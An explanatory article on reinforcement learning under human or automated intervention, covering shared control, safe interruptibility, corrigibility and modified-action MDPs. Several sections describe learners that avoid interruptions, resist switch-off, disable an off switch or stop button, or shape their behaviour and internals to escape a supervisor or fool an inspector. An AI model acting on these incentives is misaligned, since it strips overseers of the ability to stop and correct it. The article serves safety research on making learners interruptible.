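# Reinforcement learning when a human or another agent controls part of the trajectory

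## One trajectory with two decision-makers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, tries actions in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The standard theory assumes that the learner chooses every action, but in many working systems a person or another program can intervene. For example, a supervisor may grab the steering wheel, or a safety program may block a motor command. The learner then has to improve from a record of events that it only partly caused.

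*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case. A neural network drove a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car fitted with a single forward-facing camera, along 250 metres of private road. When the car left its lane and could not recover, a safety driver took control, ending the attempt, and then returned the car to the centre of the lane for the next one.

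The *state* s is what the learner knows about its situation at a given step, which for this car is the camera image, the speed and the steering angle. An *action* a is what the learner can choose, here a new steering angle and a target speed. The *policy* π is the rule that picks actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of picking action a in state s. The *reward* r is a number the learner receives after each step. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed as the reward, so the total for an attempt came to the distance the car covered before the driver stepped in. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards.

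The learner tries to maximise the *discounted return*, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The car used 0.9, so a reward ten steps later counted for about 35 per cent as much. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

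The car stored its past transitions in a *replay buffer*. The learning algorithm sampled from this buffer repeatedly, favouring transitions that its value estimates had predicted badly, and ran 250 updates in about 25 seconds between attempts. For *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best, the car added random noise to its steering and speed. Wilder noise covered more situations but was harder for the driver to anticipate, so the driver's comfort limited what the learner could try.

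In the best run, the car drove the route without an intervention after 11 training attempts, which took 15 minutes. That version used a second network to compress the camera image first. A version working from raw pixels took 35 attempts, and the driver still had to intervene once. Driving straight at constant speed required 11 interventions. These are the best results for each model on one short road.

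The car did not learn from the driver's own steering, but the driver still influenced its learning by deciding when reward stopped. Kendall and colleagues predicted that a learner rewarded for distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, and that as it improves, interventions become rare and provide less of a training signal.

### How learners use a trajectory

Two classic algorithms estimate action values from single steps of experience. After taking a in s, receiving r and arriving in s′, they make these updates:

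| Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|
| Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)] | Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)] |

Q-learning and Sarsa both move the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows. For the value of what follows, Q-learning uses the value of the best next action b, whether or not anyone takes it, while Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action taken next. Q-learning is therefore *off-policy*, meaning that it learns about one policy from the behaviour of another. Sarsa is *on-policy* because it learns the value of the behaviour that produced the data.

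The difference shows in a standard exercise where a learner crosses a grid beside a cliff. The learner loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and it picks its move at random one time in ten. Q-learning's values describe play without random moves, so it learns the shortest path, along the edge, and sometimes falls. Sarsa takes the random moves into account and learns a longer, safer path. A supervisor who sometimes acts in the learner's place is, for both methods, another source of actions the learner did not choose.

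Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters to make actions followed by high returns more probable. Their basic formula assumes that the policy itself drew each action. Evolution strategies score whole episodes rather than single actions. They add random noise to the parameters, run episodes with each altered copy, and shift the parameters towards the copies that scored well. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed this approach as a substitute for step-by-step methods. A second controller's actions affect the update only through these scores.

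### Forms of shared control

A *second controller* is any human, program or model that chooses some of the actions in the learner's trajectory. The *proposed action* is the action the learner's policy selects, and the *executed action* is the action the car or robot carries out. A *gate* is the rule or person that determines which controller acts at each step. An *intervention* is any step or stretch of steps in which the second controller stops the learner or acts in its place.

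| Form | What happens | Who runs the gate | What the learner usually observes | Second controller after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Another action replaces one proposed action | A supervisor or a program | The result, sometimes the replacement | Varies |
| Takeover | The second controller acts for several steps, then returns control | A human, or a rule based on risk | Often the whole corrected stretch | Usually leaves |
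| Emergency stop | A fixed stopping routine halts the learner | A human or a sensor limit | An episode that ends or pauses | Often stays |
| Shield | An automatic filter blocks or replaces actions it judges unsafe | The filter | The result, sometimes the replacement | Stays or leaves |
| Blended control | The system executes a weighted mix of two actions | Nobody; a weight replaces the gate | The result of the mix | Varies |
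| Delegation | The learner asks a mentor to act or advise | The learner | The mentor's action or advice | Stays if a mentor remains on call |
| Alternating turns | Each controller acts in its turn | The order of play | The other's move or its effect | Stays, perhaps as a new partner |

Robotics offers examples of nearly every kind of gate. In DAgger, an imitation-learning method, a human is always available to label the states the learner visits with the correct action. *BEE* (2026), a paper on human-assisted robot learning, describes HG-DAgger as letting the human judge when to take over and ThriftyDAgger as tying takeovers to a risk budget. *UniIntervene* (2026) lets a program decide. At every step, the program estimates the value of the proposed action and computes a trigger score from the recent trend in those estimates. When the score crosses a threshold, the program replaces the policy's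 action with a short sequence of recovery actions and adds the resulting transitions to the replay buffer. A human can still take over if the recovery fails.

In some systems, neither decision-maker alone determines who has control. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, model takeover between a human and an automatic controller as a cooperative game and prove that the game has equilibria even when the human's intent is uncertain. Blended control combines both parties' actions instead of switching between them. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), where the learner is a human student driver, the executed driving command is α times the automation's action plus 1 − α times the student's, with separate weights for steering and braking.

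Engineers also choose how much of an intervention enters the learner's data. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), an on-policy algorithm must store the action it proposed, even if a safety filter changed it. An off-policy algorithm may store either its proposed action or the filter's safe one. If it stores the safe action, the filter serves as an expert to learn from.

Whether the second controller stays after training is a separate choice from who decides when control switches. The Twizy's safety driver remained responsible for the car during its tests, though in the best run there was nothing to correct. In the simulations of *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert takes over during training when a risk signal crosses a threshold, and the trained policy then drives the same scenarios alone. The policy handles all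 four illustrated cases, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how it would handle dangers the expert never had to correct.

### Folding the second controller into the environment

By convention, anything the learner cannot change at will counts as part of its environment, including the motors in a robot's own arm. A second controller can also count as part of the environment.

Suppose that the learner proposes action a in state s. With probability g(s,a) the gate gives control to the second controller, which picks action b with probability m(b|s). So a itself takes effect with probability 1 − g(s,a), and each possible b with probability g(s,a) m(b|s). Adding up the ways of reaching s′ gives

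P′(s′|s,a) = (1 − g(s,a)) P(s′|s,a) + g(s,a) Σ_b m(b|s) P(s′|s,b)

and the expected reward R follows the same pattern:

R′(s,a) = (1 − g(s,a)) R(s,a) + g(s,a) Σ_b m(b|s) R(s,b)

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so P′ gives valid transition probabilities, and it depends only on s and a. The learner therefore faces an ordinary MDP, called the *induced environment*, with the same states and actions as before. With finitely many states and actions, this MDP has an optimal policy, and Q-learning finds it under its usual conditions, provided that each update credits the proposed action a rather than the action b that replaced it.

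Where g is 0, nothing changes. In a state where g is 1 for every action, all proposals have the same value, so the learner's choice has no effect. If the human's rule is a plain yes or no, averaging g over the policy's proposals gives the probability that the human rejects the learner's next proposal. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) defines this probability for cars that learn while a human can take over.

Most of the other forms need only small changes to the formula:

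- A shield's replacement usually depends on what the learner proposed, so m(b|s) becomes m(b|s,a).
- A takeover lasts several steps, so the state must include a marker of who is in control.
- With alternating turns, one step of the induced environment runs from one of the learner's moves to its next, with the partner's reply in between.
- In blended control, the mixed action takes the place of a, averaged over what the second controller might contribute.

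The induced environment can reward different behaviour from the original. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for rounding a corner properly and 2 for cutting it, but cutting it leads to a crash with a reward of −10 unless a driver steers the car back in time, which happens with probability p. Ignoring discounting, cutting the corner has an expected return of 2 − 10(1 − p). This exceeds 1 when the driver is more than 90 per cent reliable, so a learner that maximises return should then cut the corner.

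The closest published counterpart of this construction is work on shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares treating such a shield as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. If the shield is part of the environment, an unsafe policy learns in a safeguarded environment, and its value estimates have to capture the shield's effect indirectly. If the shield is part of the policy, the training signal passes through the shield's calculation, so the learner gets direct information about how changing its proposal changes the executed action. In both cases, several unsafe proposals can lead to the same safe action and therefore to identical returns, which the paper calls action aliasing. The learner then can't use returns alone to choose between those proposals.

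### A protocol for any learner

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) builds a general method on much the same idea. A *protocol program* sits between the learner, the human and the environment, and treats the learner and the environment as black boxes. The human can use it to change the actions that reach the environment, the states the learner observes, the rewards the learner receives, or any combination of these. Reward shaping, training in simulation and action blocking can all be written as protocol programs, and none of them depends on the learning algorithm.

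Their example of blocking is a grid with a goal worth 1 and lava pits worth −200. When the learner tries to step into lava, the program sends no action to the real environment. It reports to the learner that it is still in the same square and has received a penalty at least as bad as the lava's. That is the effect of the move in the induced environment, and the learner's observations don't show whether a human or the environment produced it.

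This works even if the human knows the optimal action values only approximately. Suppose the human's estimate of each action's optimal value is never wrong by more than β, and the human blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate in that state. The best action is never blocked, because errors of up to β in two estimates can put it at most 2β behind. A permitted action can be at most 4β worse than the best one, because the rule tolerates a gap of 2β and each of the two estimates can be wrong by β. Abel and colleagues state this as a bound on the value of the learner's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single such action followed by optimal play. A learner that took the worst permitted action at every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is ten times the single-action bound when γ is 0.9.

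Their experiments were small and used a program in place of the human. In a simplified version of Pong with a speed limit on the paddle, the unprotected learner had nearly caught up with the protected one after 400,000 actions, but its total return over that period was about five times worse. The blocking program also stores every forbidden pair of state and action. In a small environment, the human can therefore stop after the learner has tried each catastrophic action once, and the program can do the blocking alone. Larger environments need a classifier that generalises from the human's decisions. The classifier has to catch every catastrophe, even though the cases it meets change with the learner's behaviour.

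Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, think that treating outside help as just part of the environment handicaps the learner unnecessarily. A learner whose trainer says "left" would have to find out by trial what the word means, although its designers could have built the meaning in. They also allow the learner to ask for advice, which is difficult under a protocol that takes no account of how the learner works. Abel and colleagues concede that their learner cannot ask the human informative questions. The objection is mostly about speed. The induced environment gives the correct optimum for a learner with a given second controller, but a learner that treats a correction as just another transition may take much longer to find it.

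### Four conditions

The derivation of P′ relies on three assumptions about the second controller. Whether the resulting policy is useful after training depends on a fourth.

The second controller has to be fixed. If g or m changes during training, P′ changes with it, and the older transitions in the replay buffer describe an environment that no longer exists. *UniIntervene++* (2026) deliberately gives up this condition. Its intervention agent, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control, learns online together with the policy. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the folding works equally well from the second controller's side, by writing a decision process for the safety filter in which the learner's policy is part of the dynamics. When both sides learn at once, neither has a stable environment. *HAIM-DRL* argues that experts with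 different takeover habits can all keep training safe, as driving instructors do. But replacing one such expert with another changes the learner's environment, and an expert who adapts to the learner keeps changing it.

The second controller must also act only on what the learner can observe. If it responds to a hidden cause that lasts for more than one step, the same state and proposal lead to different outcomes for reasons the learner cannot recover, and the problem is no longer an MDP in the observed states. Kendall and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they had to end an episode because other drivers wanted to use the road, which was unrelated to how the car was driving. They added an "undo" command that discarded the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. Without it, the update would have penalized the steering that preceded the stop.

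The third requirement is that interventions depend only on the current state and the proposed action. A supervisor who studies the policy's test results before deciding how closely to watch it violates this requirement. The effect of an action in one state then depends on what the policy would do in other states, which no transition table P′(s′|s,a) can represent. Dependence on recent events is easier to handle, by adding those events to the state. Modified-action MDPs, in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy specifies, can represent dependence on the policy itself.

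Finally, the second controller has to remain after training, or the learner will have optimised for P′ but must act in P. *Safety Filtering While Training* accepts that a learner may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it, and regards this as harmless when the filter stays in place. Human rescuers create the same difficulty. *ReF-HIL* (2026) points out that when a person secures a success late in an attempt, this can raise the estimated value of the learner's earlier mistakes. The car that cuts corners earns 2 each time under a perfectly reliable driver, but loses 8 if it does the same after the driver leaves.

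## Interruptions that a learner can be made to ignore

The car that cuts corners relies too much on its rescuer, but a learner can also make the opposite mistake and avoid places where a supervisor tends to step in. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying pays more because it is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Going outside now earns 0.5 on average, which gives the robot more reason to stay inside and sort.

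The robot is responding sensibly to its induced environment, in which rain ruins half the trips. But its designers wanted the best policy for the original task, and did not intend the rescues to teach it about the value of carrying boxes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore ask how a learner can go through repeated *interruptions*, in which someone temporarily imposes a fixed policy such as stopping, and still learn what it would have learned without them. They assume that the reward function is correct. If it were wrong, an interruption could be evidence of the error, and a learner built to ignore interruptions would discard that evidence.

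### The interruption scheme

Their solution is to count the interruption as part of the learner's own behaviour instead of as part of the environment. An interruption scheme has three components:

- The *initiation function* I gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. A cliff sensor or an operator's remote control might set it.
- The *bound* θ is the probability that the learner complies when I calls for an interruption. It can change from step to step.
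- The *interruption policy* π^INT chooses the actions during the interruption, for example backing away from the cliff.

If π is the learner's ordinary policy, the policy that it actually follows is

INT_θ(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) π^INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

This is the same mixture that produced the induced environment, with θI as the gate and π^INT as the second controller. But the mixture now describes the learner's behavior, and the transition probabilities P are unchanged. Even if I depends on past events, the Markov property still holds, because I affects only the choice of action.

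The interruption has to consist of actions that the learner could have taken itself. A command that makes the warehouse robot drive home meets this requirement, but picking the robot up while it is trying to fetch a box does not, because the robot would then record an attempt to fetch a box that ended indoors with no reward.

*Safe interruptibility* is a condition on what happens in the long run. Take the history h that the interruptible policy has produced up to some step. Let V\*(h) be the value of acting optimally from there with no further interruptions, and V^π(h) the value of following the ordinary policy π from there, also without interruptions. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which

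V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability one. A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero. In either version the learner ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. The bound must rise to 1 because a stop button that the learner sometimes disregards is not much use.

Designers could avoid the problem by training the learner without interruptions and adding the interruption rule afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong instead study learners that keep learning while people interrupt them.

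### A two-state example

An example shows why maximising reward under interruption is the wrong target. In state s₁, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the learner in s₁, while action a gives 1 and leads to s₂. In s₂, action a gives 1 and action b gives 0, but interruptions, which happen only in this state, force the learner to take b. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without interruptions, the learner should always take a. It then earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Always taking b in s₁ gives 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

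Now suppose that θ is at least 0.5. Starting in s₁, a learner that favours a earns 1 on the first step and at most 0.5 on average on the second, which discounting reduces to 0.25. All later steps together add at most 0.5, even without further interruptions. The total is at most 1.75, less than 1.8, so a learner that takes interruptions into account should stay in s₁. It is then never interrupted again, and its policy remains 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum at every step. Because that gap does not shrink, the policy is not safely interruptible.

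The break-even point is lower than 0.5 if both actions in s₂ lead back to s₁. The value V of favouring a then satisfies

V = 1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.25V, so V = 2 − 2θ/3

which equals 1.8 when θ is 0.3. Under that assumption, a supervisor whose interruptions take effect more than three times in ten makes avoidance the better-paid choice.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa value the next state differently, and that difference determines which one is safely interruptible. The table gives the values each method approaches in s₁ as θ goes to 1, again assuming both actions in s₂ lead back to s₁.

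| Method | Next action used in the update | Value of a in s₁ | Value of b in s₁ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | 2 | 1.9 | a |
| Sarsa | The one the learner actually takes, forced or not | 1.45 | 1.8 | b |
| Safe Sarsa | A fresh draw from the ordinary policy | 2 | 1.9 | a |

When an interruption forces b in s₂, Q-learning correctly learns that b earns 0 there. It still values s₂ by its best action, so the forced move does not lower the value of going there. Sarsa uses the forced move as the next action in its update, so it learns the value of the interruptible policy, including the losses. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safe Sarsa* differs from Sarsa only in drawing the next action for the update from the ordinary policy, even if an interruption makes the learner do something else. The values it converges to therefore do not depend on θ.

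Q-learning ignores the interruptions only if the system records the executed action. Suppose the learner proposes a in s₂, an interruption forces b, and a single line of logging code stores the reward of 0 under a. Q-learning then learns the induced environment and also avoids s₂ once θ is above 0.3.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, such as policy gradients, can be made safe as easily.

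### The cost of exploration

These convergence results require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. If a supervisor always interrupted at the edge of a cliff, the learner would never find out what its other actions do there. So θ can approach 1, but only slowly.

In one schedule that works, the learner picks a random action with probability c/√n and θ is 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If there are m actions, an action that the interruption policy would not choose and the learner does not currently rate best still has a probability of at least cc′/(mn) of being taken on each visit. The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the learner keeps returning to that action. If the probability of a random action and 1 − θ both shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², which has a finite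 sum, and the learner could eventually stop trying the action.

With two actions and both constants set to 1, this formula guarantees only about seven expected trials of a disfavoured action in the first million visits to a state where the supervisor always tries to interrupt. The stop button is also unreliable at first, and on the hundredth visit the learner still has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

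The requirement is also awkward for physical machines, as the cliff example shows. The learner has to go over the edge infinitely often, and it has to be able to climb back up each time because the theorems assume that every state can be reached from every other. Supervisors mostly want to interrupt in situations where repeated falls are unacceptable and recovery can't be assumed.

### Deleting the interrupted episodes

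If a supervisor can interrupt freely, deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data can still leave the learner biased. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a note that Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives an example. A learner chooses between an option worth γ/2 and a gamble worth γ/3, which can end in a good state worth 2/3 or in a bad one. Each time the gamble ends in the bad state, the supervisor interrupts and the system deletes the episode. Only the good results remain in the data, so the gamble appears to be worth 2γ/3. The learner switches to it and is interrupted more often than before.

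The bias remains even if the supervisor interrupts at the bad state with a constant probability slightly below 1, because deletion still depends on how the gamble turned out. The Twizy's "undo" command carried less of this risk, because it was meant for stops unrelated to the car's driving.

### Idealised agents and compensation

Q-learning and Sarsa need small, well-behaved environments, but some worries about interruption concern far more capable agents. *Utility indifference*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives the usual argument that an agent will, by default, resist being switched off if it understands that this would leave its goals unfulfilled. Orseau and Armstrong offer a counterexample to the idea that such resistance is inevitable.

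Orseau and Armstrong's agent is a modified version of one designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. It works through a list of all computable deterministic environments, adopts the first one consistent with everything it has observed, and acts optimally for that environment. It occasionally explores at random, in runs that slowly get longer. Orseau and Armstrong make it explore more often, so that θ can rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), where t counts the steps. They prove that the agent satisfies the weaker version of safe interruptibility in every computable deterministic environment.

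The proof is by contradiction. If the agent settled on a wrong model that kept reducing its reward, some finite sequence of actions would expose the error. Interruptions become more likely over time, but slowly enough that the agent will eventually complete the sequence during an exploration run and discard the model. No real computer could run this agent. The guarantee also covers only the agent's long-run average, so an agent that disabled its stop button early on could still satisfy it.

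An older approach, which Armstrong proposed in 2015, gives the learner *compensatory rewards* to make up for what it loses when interrupted. In the two-state example, being forced to take b in s₂ loses the learner a reward of 1, so if both actions lead back to s₁, an extra reward of 1 restores the value of the original policy to 2. If the extra reward is too small, the learner still has some reason to avoid s₂, and if it is too large, the learner has a reason to seek interruptions.

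Nate Soares, Armstrong and others extended this into *utility indifference*, which aims to make an agent indifferent to whether its programmers later change its goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2016 announcement *New paper* treats this and safe interruptibility as separate parts of *corrigibility*, an agent's disposition to help its operators correct or replace it rather than resist them. Safe interruptibility covers interference with an agent's everyday actions rather than changes to its goals. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that they have no preference about how long they run before shutdown.

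Operators sometimes want a learner to plan for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is switched off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot should prepare for this, perhaps by not starting a delicate job at 1:55, but a learner that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that scheduled interruptions need a completely different solution.

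### Several learners at once

Two learners that are each safely interruptible alone can still learn to prevent interruptions when they learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by tailgating, despite the penalty. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

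When Adam brakes, he interrupts his own car, but for Bob's car the braking is part of the environment. An interruption can therefore be treated as the learner's own behaviour only for the learner it interrupts.

The original definition also compares a learner with an optimal policy, but when there are several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* in terms of single updates. Their definition requires that every action still occur infinitely often in every state as θ rises to 1, and that the probabilities of the next update not depend on θ, given the current value tables, state and action.

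Q-learners meet this definition if they observe everyone's actions and explore enough, but not if they observe only their own actions, even in a game with a single state. For example, suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force player A to choose 0 and player B to choose 1. If B currently prefers 1 and makes a random choice with probability ε, A earns the reward with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ) when it plays 0. With ε at 0.1, this is 5 per cent without interruptions and 0.5 per cent when θ is 0.9. A's estimate of the value of playing 0 therefore depends on how often B is interrupted.

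El Mhamdi and colleagues send every learner a signal at the end of each step saying whether anyone was interrupted, and leave interrupted steps out of the learning data. This does not create the bias in the gambling example, because an interruption under this scheme is independent of the step's outcome, given the state and the joint action. Removing interrupted steps therefore does not favour good results over bad ones, but it can remove a great deal of data. If the supervisors of two learners try to interrupt at every step and θ is 0.9 for each, only 1 per cent of the steps remain. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that real operators would interrupt less often, which would allow faster schedules for θ. They also accept that if the learners could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may still influence which one they reach, because interruptions make some situations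 more common in the data.

### From tables to approximations

All the guarantees for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update in one state changes the estimates in others, and how often each state appears matters. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push the learner into. They suggest drawing more of the training data from periods when nobody has interrupted for a long time, but they leave neural networks to future work.

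Möhn's *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning* reports an informal experiment with a learner that uses a linear approximation instead of a table or a neural network. The learner moves a cart to balance a pole, and an interruption ends the episode whenever the cart goes more than 1.0 units to the right of centre. Möhn compared the cart's average position with and without interruptions, excluding the part of each uninterrupted run after the cart crossed that line.

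| Method | Average position without interruptions | Average position with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa | −0.056 | −0.116 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 |

Both learners spent their time further to the left when interrupted, and Q-learning shifted more than Sarsa(λ). Möhn had earlier concluded that interruptions noticeably influence both methods, but withdrew that conclusion after finding flaws in the first experiment and large differences between runs. The new data left him with "more questions than answers".

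Even a clear shift by Q-learning would not contradict the theorem. Q-learning is protected because it values the next state by the best action available there, but when an interruption ends the episode, there is no next state to value. The learner loses all the reward it could have earned by continuing. Möhn also kept the rate of random actions fixed at 0.1 and did not increase θ over time. He suggests that a fairer test would switch the learner to another policy during an interruption and then let it carry on.

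## What a learner optimises when its actions are overridden

Interruptions leave Q-learning's objective unchanged only if the system records the executed action. Which action the system records also matters for every other kind of override. Suppose a learner makes a single decision. A risky action gives a reward of 10, but 80 per cent of the time a supervisor replaces it with a safe action that gives a reward of 1. A moderate action gives a reward of 4, and the supervisor never replaces it.

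If the log stores the proposed action, a fifth of the entries for "risky" have a reward of 10 and the rest have a reward of 1. The learner values the risky action at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 and learns to choose the moderate one. If the log stores the executed action, it lists overridden steps under "safe" and lists a step under "risky" only when the risky action was executed. The learner then values the risky action at 10 and keeps proposing it.

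| The log stores | Value of risky | Value of moderate | The learner proposes | Average pay under supervision | Pay after the supervisor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 2.8 | 4 | Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| The executed action | 10 | 4 | Risky | 2.8 | 10 |

Both values are accurate. The right one to use is 2.8 if the supervision is permanent, or 10 if it is temporary and the reward accounts for every harm the supervisor was trying to prevent.

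To reach the estimate of 10, the learner also needs the supervisor to let some risky actions through, just as safe interruptibility requires interruptions to fail occasionally.

### Modified-action MDPs

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a general model of this situation, the *modified-action MDP*. It adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a|π,s), the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this probability equals π(a|s).

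The learner therefore has two policies. The *virtual policy* π is the one it specifies, and the *empirical policy* P_A(a|π,s) is the one an onlooker would see. In the one-step example, if the learner proposes the risky action with probability p, the system executes it with probability 0.2p and adds the remaining 0.8p to the probability of the safe action.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, including what the policy would do in other states. The interruption scheme for safe interruptibility is a special case that uses only the policy's probabilities in the current state. So is a rule that forbids some actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The general form is needed to model a supervisor who examines the internal activations of a policy network and lets the learner proceed only if they look acceptable. The model also covers unintended changes, such as a damaged motor or errors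 from compressing a network to fit on small hardware.

### Four objectives that come apart

In an ordinary MDP, several definitions of the best policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt show that these definitions stop being equivalent when the executed action can differ from the learner's choice.

| Objective | Condition | Algorithm | Which overrides affect the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | The policy has the highest expected return under P_A | Evolution strategies | Present and future |
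| Bellman optimality | Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max_b Q(s′,b)] | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from π | Virtual Sarsa | None |
| Empirical policy value | Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A | Empirical Sarsa | Future only |

In the last three rows, a is the executed action and the policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

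The Bellman optimality equation doesn't contain P_A, so its solution gives the optimal policy of the underlying MDP whatever the supervisor does. The two-line proof extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning from interruptions to every override P_A can describe. The virtual policy value leads to the same policy, because a policy that always picks the best action according to its own values is optimal. Virtual Sarsa draws a′ the same way as Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa.

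The empirical policy value Q(s,a) correctly gives the value of executing a now and continuing under supervision. But a learner that picks the action with the highest Q accounts for overrides only at later steps and assumes that the system will execute its current choice. The one-step example has no later steps, so Empirical Sarsa proposes the risky action there, just as Q-learning does, and only reward maximisation leads to the moderate action.

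Langlois and Everitt prove convergence for the three tabular algorithms. Each must execute every action in every state infinitely often, and the step size α must shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n on the nth visit. Q-learning then reaches the optimal values of the underlying MDP with probability one. Virtual Sarsa does the same if its random exploration also falls to zero. Empirical Sarsa needs its exploration to fall to zero too, and it converges only if its equations have a solution. All three proofs use the fact that the update multiplies any error in the next state's value by γ, so errors shrink as long as the rule for choosing a′ converges.

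Random exploration by the learner does not guarantee the first condition, because the supervisor may override a particular action every time the learner chooses it. Evolution strategies have no comparable guarantee, because they search locally and can stop at a local optimum.

The equations for Empirical Sarsa can also have no solution. Suppose there is a single decision state where action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. A learner that always chooses action 3 should value it at 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and switch to action 1. But if it chooses action 3 with probability below 1, the overrides stop, and action 3 becomes worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The learner should then always choose action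 3, which brings the overrides back, so no policy satisfies the equations.

### The on-policy explanation

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) attributed these differences to whether learning is off-policy or on-policy. They argued that off-policy methods such as Q-learning are unaffected by interruptions because they do not depend on which policy produced the data, and that on-policy methods such as Sarsa and policy gradients are affected unless they are modified to prevent this.

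Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to the general rule. It is on-policy, because it learns the value of its current policy, yet it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but all three algorithms produce different results. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the objective an algorithm satisfies in the long run determines how it responds to overrides.

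### Two ways to escape an override

A learner that responds to overrides can avoid them in two ways. It can steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a preference for policies that do this an *adversarial state incentive*. The learner can also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in at the current moment. It might choose actions that narrowly avoid triggering a constraint, or develop a network whose internals look harmless to an inspector. They call a preference for these policies an *adversarial policy incentive*.

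They find these incentives using influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows showing what affects what. An algorithm has a reason to adapt to P_A only if P_A affects some reward by two routes, one through the choice of policy and one that bypasses it. If the routes meet before the policy has affected any state, the diagram allows a policy incentive. If they meet at a state or later, it allows a state incentive. Reward maximisation allows both incentives, the empirical policy value allows only the state incentive, and Bellman optimality and the virtual policy value allow neither.

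In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, find the diagram unclear because one of its arrows could suggest that the learner sees the result of an override before choosing its action. Their version separates each decision from the rule that produces it. The learner's rule can adapt to the supervisor's habits during training, but no single decision can depend on an override that has not happened yet.

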